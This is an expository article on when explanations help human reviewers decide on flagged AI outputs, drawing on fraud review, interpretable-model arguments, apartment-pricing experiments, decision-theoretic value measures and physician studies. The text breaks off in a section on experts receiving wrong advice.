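# How useful an explanation is to the person reviewing a flagged AI output

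## What makes an explanation useful to a reviewer

Organizations that run AI systems often have a person review certain outputs before they take effect. A filter, an automated monitor or a user flags outputs for review, such as a post that may break a platform's rules, a card payment that may be fraudulent, a diagnosis that a doctor doubts, or a command that an AI agent is about to run. The reviewer releases the item, blocks it or passes it on, usually within seconds or minutes. Over the past decade, researchers have built many methods for explaining why a model produced a given output, hoping that the explanations will help people make better decisions. Whether an explanation helps depends on who is reading it, how long they have and what they must decide.

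A *flagged output* is any AI output, action or case that a filter, monitor or user has marked for human review, and the *reviewer* is the person who decides what happens to it. An *explanation* is anything the reviewer sees, besides the case itself and the AI's output or score, that is meant to show why the AI produced that output. *Escalation* means passing the item to a slower and usually more expert review. The *time budget* is the time a reviewer can spend on one item, which depends on the number of items and the hours available.

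### One flagged payment, three readers

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online merchant that used a model to detect card fraud. The model gave every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant's system automatically approved orders that scored below 500, about 82 percent, and refused those above 617, about 3 percent. Fraud analysts reviewed the orders in between. They saw the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history, and they could approve the order, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst. About 15 percent of the orders under review were fraudulent, a share known as the *base rate*.

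Suppose an order for a $900 camera scores 560. A panel beside the score lists the two facts that raised it most: the shipping address differs from the billing address, and the buyer is using a new device.

An analyst working through the queue has forty seconds. The order details already contain both facts shown in the panel, so the panel helps only if it makes the analyst notice them sooner, and reading it takes up some of the forty seconds. A senior analyst has ten minutes and knows that many people send presents to other addresses in December. The panel gives her a reason to phone the cardholder, because it shows that the score rests on facts that could be innocent. The model's developer has a day and doesn't need to decide about this camera. The developer wants to know whether the model scores gift orders too high in general. One panel is little help with that, but thousands might help,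 together with the training data and the model's structure.

### Kinds of explanation

The panel is a *feature attribution*, which lists the parts of the input that affected the output and by how much. For images, it is often a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Similar examples* are earlier cases that the model treats as close to the present one. A *written rationale* is a justification in ordinary prose, which a language model can write after the fact for its own output or another system's. A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text a language model produces on the way to its answer. Researchers produce *descriptions of internal features* by looking inside a neural network for patterns of activity that correspond to some concept and labeling those patterns in words.

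These kinds of explanation differ in *verifiability*, which is how far an explanation lets the reviewer check the output with less effort than doing the task. The analyst can confirm a mismatched address at a glance. A label on an internal feature gives the analyst nothing they can check in forty seconds, although a developer could alter the input and see whether the feature responds.

### The case for interpretable models

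Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that much of this work takes the wrong approach. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. Most researchers at the time explained a black box by building a second, simpler model to imitate it. The imitation must differ from the original in some cases, because otherwise nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and because the reader cannot tell which cases those are, they have reason to doubt every explanation.

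An explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American crime data, so an accurate imitation of a model that predicts rearrest from age and history alone could give the defendant's race as its reason, even though the original never used race. Other explanations are true but uninformative. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, the first giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the second the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

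Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly, so that the explanation is the computation itself. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy is often negligible, despite the usual objection that such models are less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model had similar error rates. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1 percent. Because the team could read the results, they found faults in the data, and fixing those helped far more than changing the algorithm.

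There is also a general reason to expect readable models elsewhere. Many different models usually come close to the best accuracy on a finite data set, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. A larger set is more likely to contain at least one model simple enough to read. This is a reason to search for one, though Rudin grants that the search can be computationally hard.

A reviewer may have relevant information that is missing from the model. A judge who sees that the present crime was unusually grave has to adjust the score by hand, but with a black box cannot tell whether the score already includes gravity. COMPAS does not include it, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Adding an explanation model to a black box also leaves two models to troubleshoot. Long inputs are another source of error. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries independently, a form with 130 entries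 contains at least one error about 73 percent of the time.

In its strongest form, then, the view is that interpretability belongs to the model, and that anyone who wants it must build it in from the start. The mathematics has the same shape. To find a good rule-based model, Rudin minimizes

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*)

over all candidate models *f*, where size counts the rules or conditions and λ is the accuracy one would give up to be rid of one of them. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Nothing in the expression refers to a reader. The size of the model is the same for the developer with a day and the analyst with forty seconds.

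Rudin's definition is less strict than the formula. Rudin treats interpretability as domain-specific and allows that a model may qualify by being "useful to someone", which leaves open who that someone is. The evidence also comes mostly from risk scores and other tabular problems, with some from image classifiers that compare parts of a picture to stored examples. Many flagged outputs now come from large language models, and nobody has a three-rule substitute for those.

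### Interpretability for a person and a task

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) define interpretability relative to the reader, as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in what it discloses about its workings. They distinguish six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. In the camera order, the developer is a creator, the analyst is both operator and executor, and the buyer is a decision-subject.

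People in different roles have different needs. Tomsett and colleagues argue that creators and examiners want explanations of single outputs and also transparency, meaning information about the system's internals and training data. An executor who does not operate the system probably gains little from transparency. Tomsett and colleagues developed this scheme by discussing scenarios, and they call it a first draft. It also misses a difference that matters for review work. The queue analyst and the senior analyst have much the same role, since both decide about the same order, but they differ in skill and have very different amounts of time.

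*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It lists four features of a task that might affect what kind of explanation is needed: whether the user wants the general pattern or the reason for a single decision, which part of the problem the designers left unspecified and how badly, how much time the user has, and how experienced the user is. By these criteria, a clinician preventing an error at the bedside is similar to a moderator judging abusive language online, since both decide about one case quickly, while a scientist studying a large biological data set may have hours or days. Experience matters because experts group details into larger units. For example, a clinician who already thinks of two conditions as developmental disorders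 can hold them in mind as one unit, while a novice has to remember them separately.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses and suggest testing them with a table whose rows are real tasks and whose columns are methods of explanation. Each cell records how well people did the task with that method. If interpretability belonged to the model alone, the same methods should do best on every task, but if it depends on the person and the task, the ranking will change from task to task. Each cell holds something close to the *behavioral value* of an explanation, which is the measured change in the quality of people's decisions when they have it.

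Filling such a table is expensive, so the two researchers separate three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation has people, often laypeople, do a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal stand-in, such as the number of rules.

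The size term in Rudin's formula is a proxy of the last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, so experiments are needed to find out whether a short, visible model helps the person using it.

### What people did with a simple, visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. The presentation differed only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its formula was visible. The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom,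 plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction, then gave their own price. The version of the paper published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in pricing the apartment |
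|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

The short visible formula clearly helped people predict the model's output, but it had no measurable effect on the accuracy of their own price estimates. Having a model at all cut the error in those estimates by roughly $100,000, while the errors under the four presentations differed by at most $16,000, about 1 percent of the average price. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, so visibility alone did not help.

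The experimenters also included apartments that the model would misprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000 because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. Participants corrected this price less if they could see the formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

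*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. A person can move from one toward the other by changing their *acceptance threshold*, which is how convinced they must be to accept an output. *Discrimination* is the separate ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In the first experiment, the groups with a visible formula stayed slightly farther from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where following them helped, and closer on the three-bathroom apartment, where the prediction was badly wrong. A lower threshold would have drawn them closer in both cases, so the pattern looks like a loss of discrimination.

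People and the model also did not achieve *complementary performance*, in which the two together do better than either alone. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. On a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced by more than $400,000, people without any model came closest to the correct price.

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer did any detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing the odd layout, and that pricing the apartments first had made them look. They also thought the earlier harm might have come from people staying near the high price they had just guessed the model would give. The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing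 step and showed half the participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, against $1.32 million for those who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The gap remained without the guessing step but disappeared with the warning, which favors the idea that the numbers had kept people from noticing the layout, though the researchers did not record what participants paid attention to.

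These results weaken one part of Rudin's case. Rudin writes that a judge with a transparent score could see directly that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime. The participants could see just as directly that the formula ignored how many bathrooms an apartment can sensibly hold, but many failed to act on it. The results also show that predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are different skills, so a test of the first is little evidence of the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that people rarely have to predict a model's output at work.

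The experiments did not test faithfulness. The "black box" was the same regression with its coefficients hidden, and no group received an imitation model or any other after-the-fact explanation. The experiments therefore did not test Rudin's comparison between a readable model and an opaque one with an unreliable explanation. The participants were also laypeople in a single short session, and fraud analysts or judges might use a visible formula better.

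Rudin's claim about debugging is better supported by the way the researchers designed the study. To find apartments that the model would price badly, they read its coefficients and saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had built the model and had time to study it. Participants who could see the formula saw the same $350,000 coefficient for bathrooms, but they were paid a flat fee of a dollar or two and had more apartments to price, and they lowered the price too little.

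## Defining the decision about a flagged output

In the apartment experiments, participants named a price, and every dollar of error counted. A reviewer chooses among a few actions, so an explanation can improve their judgment without changing the outcome. To find out whether an explanation is useful, one first has to define the decision by listing the actions open to the reviewer, the possible states of the world, the loss from each action in each state, and the base rate.

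### Release, block or escalate

Suppose a flagged output is either harmful or harmless. Releasing a harmful output costs 100, in whatever unit the organization uses, and blocking a harmless one costs 10. Escalation costs 4, mostly for a senior reviewer's time, and the senior reviewer always finds the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the output is harmful, given everything the reviewer knows, the average cost of each action is:

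- release: 100*p*
- block: 10(1 − *p*)
- escalate: 4

Releasing the output has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.04, because 100*p* is then less than 4. Blocking it has the lowest expected loss when *p* is above 0.60, because 10(1 − *p*) is then less than 4. The reviewer should escalate when *p* is between those two values.

Suppose a reviewer puts the probability of harm at 0.10, then raises it to 0.25 after reading an explanation. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but the reviewer escalates either way, so the explanation has no value for this decision. If the explanation had lowered the estimate to 0.02, the reviewer would have released the output, at an average cost of 2 instead of 4.

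Nobody knows in advance whether an explanation will raise or lower the reviewer's estimate, so its value is an average over the cases. Suppose the reviewer starts at 0.10 for every item, and the explanation correctly moves half the items to 0.02 and half to 0.18. The reviewer releases the first half and escalates the second, at an average cost of 3 per item, which is 1 less than without the explanation. An explanation that moves the same items to 0.05 and 0.15 saves nothing, because the reviewer would still escalate all of them.

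Doctors have used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use for tuberculosis, where a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The test is worth ordering only if its result could move the patient's probability of having tuberculosis across the threshold at which treatment becomes the better choice, so it is of no use to a doctor who would treat even after a negative result.

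The thresholds depend on how long the senior queue is. If a backlog raises the cost of escalation to 8, the reviewer should release below 0.08 and block above 0.20. The explanation that moved the reviewer from 0.10 to 0.25 now changes the action from escalating to blocking, which lowers the expected cost by 0.5. Once escalation costs more than about 9.1, it is never the lowest-cost action, and the reviewer should switch from release to block at 0.09. If senior reviewers mistakenly release one in ten of the harmful outputs they see, the cost of escalation rises from 4 to 4 + 10*p, and the point above which blocking costs less than escalating falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

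Real costs can differ greatly from those in the example above. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for deciding when to trust a language model's verdict on a post and when to send the post to a person. The paper calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly wage, and the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when customers left over it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. At that ratio, with a well-calibrated estimate of the chance of error, a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong. The cheapest cutoff found on held-out data was near 50 percent. In the example above, an escalation costs only 4 percent as much as a missed harm, so the threshold for escalating is much lower.

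The base rate is the reviewer's starting point, and it depends partly on the filter that raised the flag. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators on seven sets of posts and prompts, each about half harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, flagged 92 percent of the harmful items but also 85 percent of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 91 percent of the harmful items and 19 percent of the harmless ones. If 3 percent of a platform's posts are harmful and these rates carry over, about 3 percent of the posts Llama flags will be harmful, compared with 13 percent of those Qwen flags. With the costs above, a reviewer who knows nothing else about an item should release it if Llama flagged it and escalate it if Qwen did.

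The choice of filter also depends on how common harmful content is and how bad each kind of error is. OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of harmful items, yet Hu finds it the best choice when harmful content is rare and the two kinds of error are equally bad, because it raised few false alarms. When misses are much worse than false alarms, models that miss fewer harmful items are favored.

### Three values of an explanation

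Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this reasoning into a general method for evaluating explanations. They start from the same actions, states, payoffs and prior probabilities, and add the *signals* a person might see: the features of the case, the model's prediction and the explanation. They also add a joint distribution that records how often each signal occurs with each state.

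The method relies on an imaginary ideal reader who knows that distribution, updates on the signal by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action. The ideal reader's average payoff from a signal *V* is

R(V) = average over *v* of [ max over actions *a* of the expected payoff of *a*, given *v* ]

When *V* is the full set of features, Guo and colleagues call this payoff the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the best average payoff someone can get if they know only the prior probabilities and must treat every case alike.

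Suppose that 10 of 100 flagged outputs are harmful and that the costs are those in the worked example. An ideal reader who knows only the base rate escalates everything, at a cost of 4 per item. Suppose also that a perfect reading of each case would sort the outputs into 60 that are certainly harmless, 30 with a probability of harm of 0.10, and 10 with a probability of 0.70. With that information, the ideal reader releases the 60 at no cost, escalates the 30 at a total cost of 120, and blocks the 10 at a total cost of 30, because three of them are harmless. The average cost is then 1.5 per item.

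Without an explanation, real reviewers release 40 of the 100 harmless outputs and escalate the other 60, for a loss of 2.4 per item. With an explanation, they recognize 10 more harmless outputs, and the loss falls to 2.0 per item.

| Who decides, and with what | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Ideal reader who knows only the base rate | 4.0 |
| Reviewers without the explanation | 2.4 |
| Reviewers with the explanation | 2.0 |
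| Ideal reader with the whole case | 1.5 |

The *theoretic value* is the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, here 2.5. It depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation, which Guo and colleagues regard as an advantage. If it is small, reading each case carefully gains little over treating them all alike, and there is no reason to expect much from any explanation.

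The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. To measure it, the researchers give the ideal reader only the decisions people made without the explanation. In the illustration, the ideal reader reaches 2.4 using those decisions, so 0.9 of the gain remains. To measure the behavioral value, researchers compare reviewers who get the explanation with randomly chosen reviewers who don't. In the illustration, the difference is 0.4, a little under half of the remaining 0.9.

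The behavioral value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the base rate. Guo and colleagues see that as a sign that the task was badly designed, because telling people the base rate might have helped them as much as the explanation did.

The theoretic value also divides into what the explanation reveals by itself and what the reader must still get from the case. The researchers show this with the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They set the payoff at 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one on a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline. Examples of similar patients carried more information by themselves than feature attributions did, but every kind of explanation carried far less than the X-ray.

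### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

The central result of the framework, Proposition 1, is that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce signal B by processing signal A, without any further knowledge of the true state, then A is at least as good as B for every decision. Someone who has the features and the prediction can run the explanation method to get the explanation, and someone who has all three can discard it. Each set of signals can therefore be produced from the other, so the two are equally good. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has all of the model's inputs.

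The proposition assumes that the ideal reader knows how features and outcomes are related across all cases and has unlimited time to compute. It also assumes that the explanation contains no outside information, so it does not cover a panel that adds a record of the cardholder's earlier disputes, which neither the model nor the analyst had before.

Most explanations add no new information, so they can help only a reader who falls short of the ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. In standard information theory, processing a message can never increase the information it carries about something else. By that measure, an encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same information about an enemy's plans, although a person can use only the decrypted text.

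Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss the reader can reach without seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing it, in both cases using only methods in 𝒱. The usable information is the difference between the two. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this difference is the ordinary measure of information, and processing X adds nothing to it. If 𝒱 contains only what a person can do by reading, decryption raises the usable information from about zero to a large amount.

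An explanation can do the same for a fraud analyst with forty seconds, whose 𝒱 is small, but add nothing for someone with the time and skill to work everything out from the order. A definition of usefulness therefore has to include the reader's limits of time, skill and attention, because without them almost every explanation would have zero value.

Guo and colleagues describe three ways a reader can fall short. The first reader works from a degraded version of the case, as a person does after skimming a long document. An explanation helps this reader if it takes less effort to use than the case itself. The second reader forms the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, for lack of time or concentration, and may gain from an explanation that shows whether to follow the prediction. The third reader does not know how cases or predictions relate to the truth. This reader cannot judge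 the explanation either, and gains only if it gives directly relevant information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

### Two earlier studies, reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two experiments in which explanations had produced opposite results. In the first, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes that other workers had been paid to write. The AI was a simple linear classifier that weighted individual words, and it was right 87 percent of the time. People working alone were right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Seeing the classifier's prediction raised their accuracy to 61.9 percent. Adding two similar reviews raised it to 69.7 percent, and adding a heatmap over the ten most heavily weighted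 words raised it to 72.5 percent.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. They deliberately matched the AI, a fine-tuned language model of that period, to human accuracy. It was right on 84 percent of the reviews, and people working alone in pilot studies were right on 85 to 87 percent. Participants in every assisted group saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and some also saw phrases that the AI or one of the researchers had highlighted.

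The reanalysis gives these behavioral values:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar examples | 0.08 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap on random words | 0.07 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 |

In the framework, human-complementary value accounts for the difference. On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much to gain. The heatmaps and examples, taken alone, carried between a quarter and two fifths of the information that people's decisions lacked. On the book and beer reviews, almost none of the explanations carried any information that people's decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations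 would have revealed this before the full experiment.

However, they made this prediction after the results were known, and for only two studies. The row for random words also points to another cause. Highlighting words at random cannot show people which words matter, yet it produced most of the gain. Lai and Tan found that people followed the classifier on 78.7 percent of reviews with the real heatmap and on 73.4 percent with the random one. If someone agreed with an 87 percent accurate classifier on 78.7 percent of reviews, chosen at random, and disagreed with it on the rest, they would be right 71.2 percent of the time. Participants with the real heatmap were right 72.5 percent of the time. How often they agreed with the classifier can therefore explain nearly all of their accuracy, leaving very little to be explained by knowing when to agree.

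This also fits the sentiment result. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and agreeing more often gains nothing if the AI is no better than the person. A low human-complementary value is therefore a good reason to expect little from an explanation. When the value is high, an explanation could help, but a positive behavioral value doesn't show that people used the information in the explanation.

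### Where the framework is hard to apply

An organization may not know how much harm each kind of error does, and the people who make its decisions may disagree with the calculation. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, formulas based on illness and death found treatment worthwhile once the probability of disease reached about 2 to 3 percent. Most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent, perhaps partly because they feel worse about a death their treatment caused than about one they failed to prevent. A reviewer who dreads blocking a legitimate customer could use thresholds just as far from the organization's, and an explanation that changes the action under one set of thresholds may not change it under the other.

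Estimates from business data also have gaps. Bachar and colleagues used an error cost that counts lost customers, so it includes harm to someone who sees a missed harmful post only if that harm drives customers away. The estimate also assigns the same cost to every error, whether the model missed a harmful post or removed a harmless one.

When the payoffs are unknown, Guo and colleagues propose a worst-case analysis. They consider simple two-action decisions, each with a different probability at which the best action switches, and calculate the value of the information for each decision. Any payoff function can be written as a combination of the payoff functions for these simple decisions, so an explanation that carries more information than another at every switching point is more informative whatever the true payoffs are. Often, though, each explanation is better over part of the range,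 and someone has to specify the payoffs to choose between them.

The framework also needs cases with known answers. A cardholder may reveal a fraudulent payment by disputing the charge weeks later, but if the analyst blocked the order, nobody may ever learn whether it was fraudulent. The biopsy example has the same problem, since the disease stays unconfirmed without a biopsy, so the researchers give every untested patient the same fixed payoff. In content moderation, the difficulty is partly that definitions of unsafe content differ. The seven collections in Hu's benchmark use several, including harmful requests, immoral acts and insults to groups, so an answer that is correct under one policy may be wrong under another.

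Estimating the benchmark takes some judgment, even when the answers are known. Every hotel review is unique, so an ideal reader who learned from the data case by case would memorize the answers and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts and checking the result on cases not used in the estimate. The values they report depend on how the texts are grouped.

Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks. A senior analyst who phones the cardholder learns something that isn't in the order data, and can then do better than a benchmark computed from that data. To test for this, Guo and colleagues give the ideal reader both the model's inputs and the decisions people made unaided. If adding the decisions improves the ideal reader's payoff, people must have been using information the model lacked, and the higher payoff becomes the new benchmark. The test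 misses knowledge that people have but don't act on, which is an important omission because an explanation may help by prompting them to use it. A note that the model never sees phone records isn't evidence about whether this order is fraudulent, but it may prompt the analyst to call the cardholder. Guo and colleagues conclude from such cases that an explanation need not be verifiable to be useful, but other researchers dispute this.

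### Other decisions about the same flag

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) arrive at a similar measure from the study of ordinary conversation. They define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected payoff after hearing it, minus their expected payoff without it. They apply this to an old example about a fatal carriage accident. A physician cites bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. All four describe parts of one chain of causes, and each picks the part that matters to the listeners, such as a jury deciding on guilt or engineers designing the next carriage.

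In another of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbor with a thatched roof asks why. The answers "because the roof was thatched" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four causal stories the neighbor considers possible, so they are equally informative. But if the neighbor is deciding whether to replace the thatch, the first answer is more useful.

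A flagged output also has several audiences. One sentence in Hu's benchmark describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. It attacks nobody, but two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it. If a platform's filter did the same to a user's post, at least four people might ask why.

| Decision | Possible actions | What the person needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Review the post | Release, block or escalate | Whether this post breaks a rule |
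| Fix the model | Retrain it, move its cutoff or leave it alone | Whether it flags harmless mentions of identity in general |
| Answer the user's appeal | Restore the post or uphold the block | Which rule the block relied on, and whether it covers these words |
| Report an incident | Report it or not, and repair a safeguard | What happened, for how long, and to how many users |

For the reviewer, highlighting the words that raised the score might be enough, since a glance shows that they are harmless. The developer needs many posts, as with the camera order. When Guo and colleagues write out model debugging as a decision problem, the action is a choice of new model and the payoff is its accuracy on a whole set of new cases. (They also use the framework for an audit of a model's training data.)

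The person answering the appeal has to compare the post with a written rule. A list of the words that most influenced the filter is a poor substitute for the rule, because a word can strongly affect the filter even if no rule forbids it. The incident investigator needs the filter's history, including which version was running and when someone last changed its cutoff, and no analysis of the post can supply that.

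The system that Bachar and colleagues built makes this kind of distinction. Its language model can label a post as breaking the policy or not, but it can also label the evidence or the policy's definition as inconclusive. Posts with unclear evidence, such as a video with no transcript, go to senior reviewers. An unclear definition is a reason to rewrite the guidelines or retrain the model, because a more experienced reviewer would apply the same incomplete rule.

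## How the reviewer's expertise changes what helps

Escalating a flagged output improves the decision only if the next reviewer knows something the first one does not. A senior fraud analyst has seen more fraud than a junior colleague, but may know no more about how the model calculates its score, and may know less about a particular shop's customers. An explanation that helps someone with one kind of knowledge can be useless to someone who has only another.

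### Knowledge of the subject, the model and the setting

Researchers usually place readers of explanations on a scale from novice to expert or group them by role, as Tomsett and colleagues did. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that both methods hide important differences. A doctor and a patient are both "executors" (decision-makers) in Tomsett's scheme, but they probably need different explanations.

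Suresh and colleagues instead ask what people know and in which context. The contexts are machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the data, such as medicine or law) and the milieu (the physical and social setting where people use the system). In each context, a person can have formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge from experience. For example, a radiologist has studied anatomy, knows how to adjust the contrast in an image viewer, and remembers patients whose X-rays were misleading.

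Suppose a hospital's AI gives an 84-year-old patient a high probability of pneumonia. The doctor on the ward suspects heart failure and flags the output. The explanation is a heatmap over the chest X-ray, brightest at the collarbones and spine.

A reviewer who knows medicine but no machine learning knows that pneumonia is in the lungs and can examine them on the X-ray. But this reviewer may not know what the bright bones mean, and may dismiss them as a display fault while still believing the AI's number.

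Someone who knows machine learning understands that the heatmap marks the parts of the image that most affected the output. They also know that models pick up shortcuts, features that correlate with a diagnosis in the training data but aren't signs of the disease. Bone density reveals age, so the model may be predicting pneumonia because the patient is old. However, this reviewer can't read the lungs to tell whether the patient has pneumonia anyway.

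A reviewer familiar with the ward may know that the hospital started using the model there last week, that nearly every patient there is over 80, and that doctors have already flagged three similar cases. If a colleague explains what the bright bones mean, this reviewer can see that the same error will probably happen again tomorrow.

Suresh and colleagues also separate what people know from what they need. A nurse with no technical training may be the first to notice that a model fails on a certain kind of patient, yet other schemes treat debugging as a job for developers. The researchers built their framework from published work and did not measure how much each kind of knowledge improves decisions. Most experiments on expertise compare people only by their knowledge of the subject.

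### Experts and non-experts with correct advice

People who know less about the subject can gain more from an explanation, at least when the AI is right. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested this with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). The 106 radiologists were the experts. The other 117 physicians worked in internal or emergency medicine, where physicians often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it.

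Each physician diagnosed eight patients online, using an X-ray, a short history and written advice that gave the findings and a diagnosis. For some patients, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that led to the diagnosis. About half the physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a radiologist had prepared all the advice and arrows, and they were all correct.

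The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042). Among the radiologists they raised it by 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). These results don't establish that the arrows helped one group more than the other, because the researchers did not test the difference between the groups. Their statistical model has a term for the arrows and a term for expertise, but none for whether the effect of the arrows depended on expertise. The two p-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the gap of 2.25 points between the groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

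If the gap is real, there are at least two possible reasons for it. One is that the radiologists were already right on most cases, which left little room for improvement (in Guo and colleagues' terms, the human-complementary value was smaller). On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. The other possible reason is that radiologists who read the findings in words already know where to look. The first reason matters more for escalation, because a senior reviewer mostly sees hard cases.

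All the advice was correct, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish whether the arrows made physicians better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice or only more willing to agree.

Another experiment found that an explanation added little for specialists. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The experiment had no comparison group of non-specialists.

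### Experts and non-experts with wrong advice

An expert should be better at catching an AI's mistakes. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same eight patients. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. People wrote all the advice, although some of it was labeled as coming from an AI, and none of it came with arrows or any other explanation.

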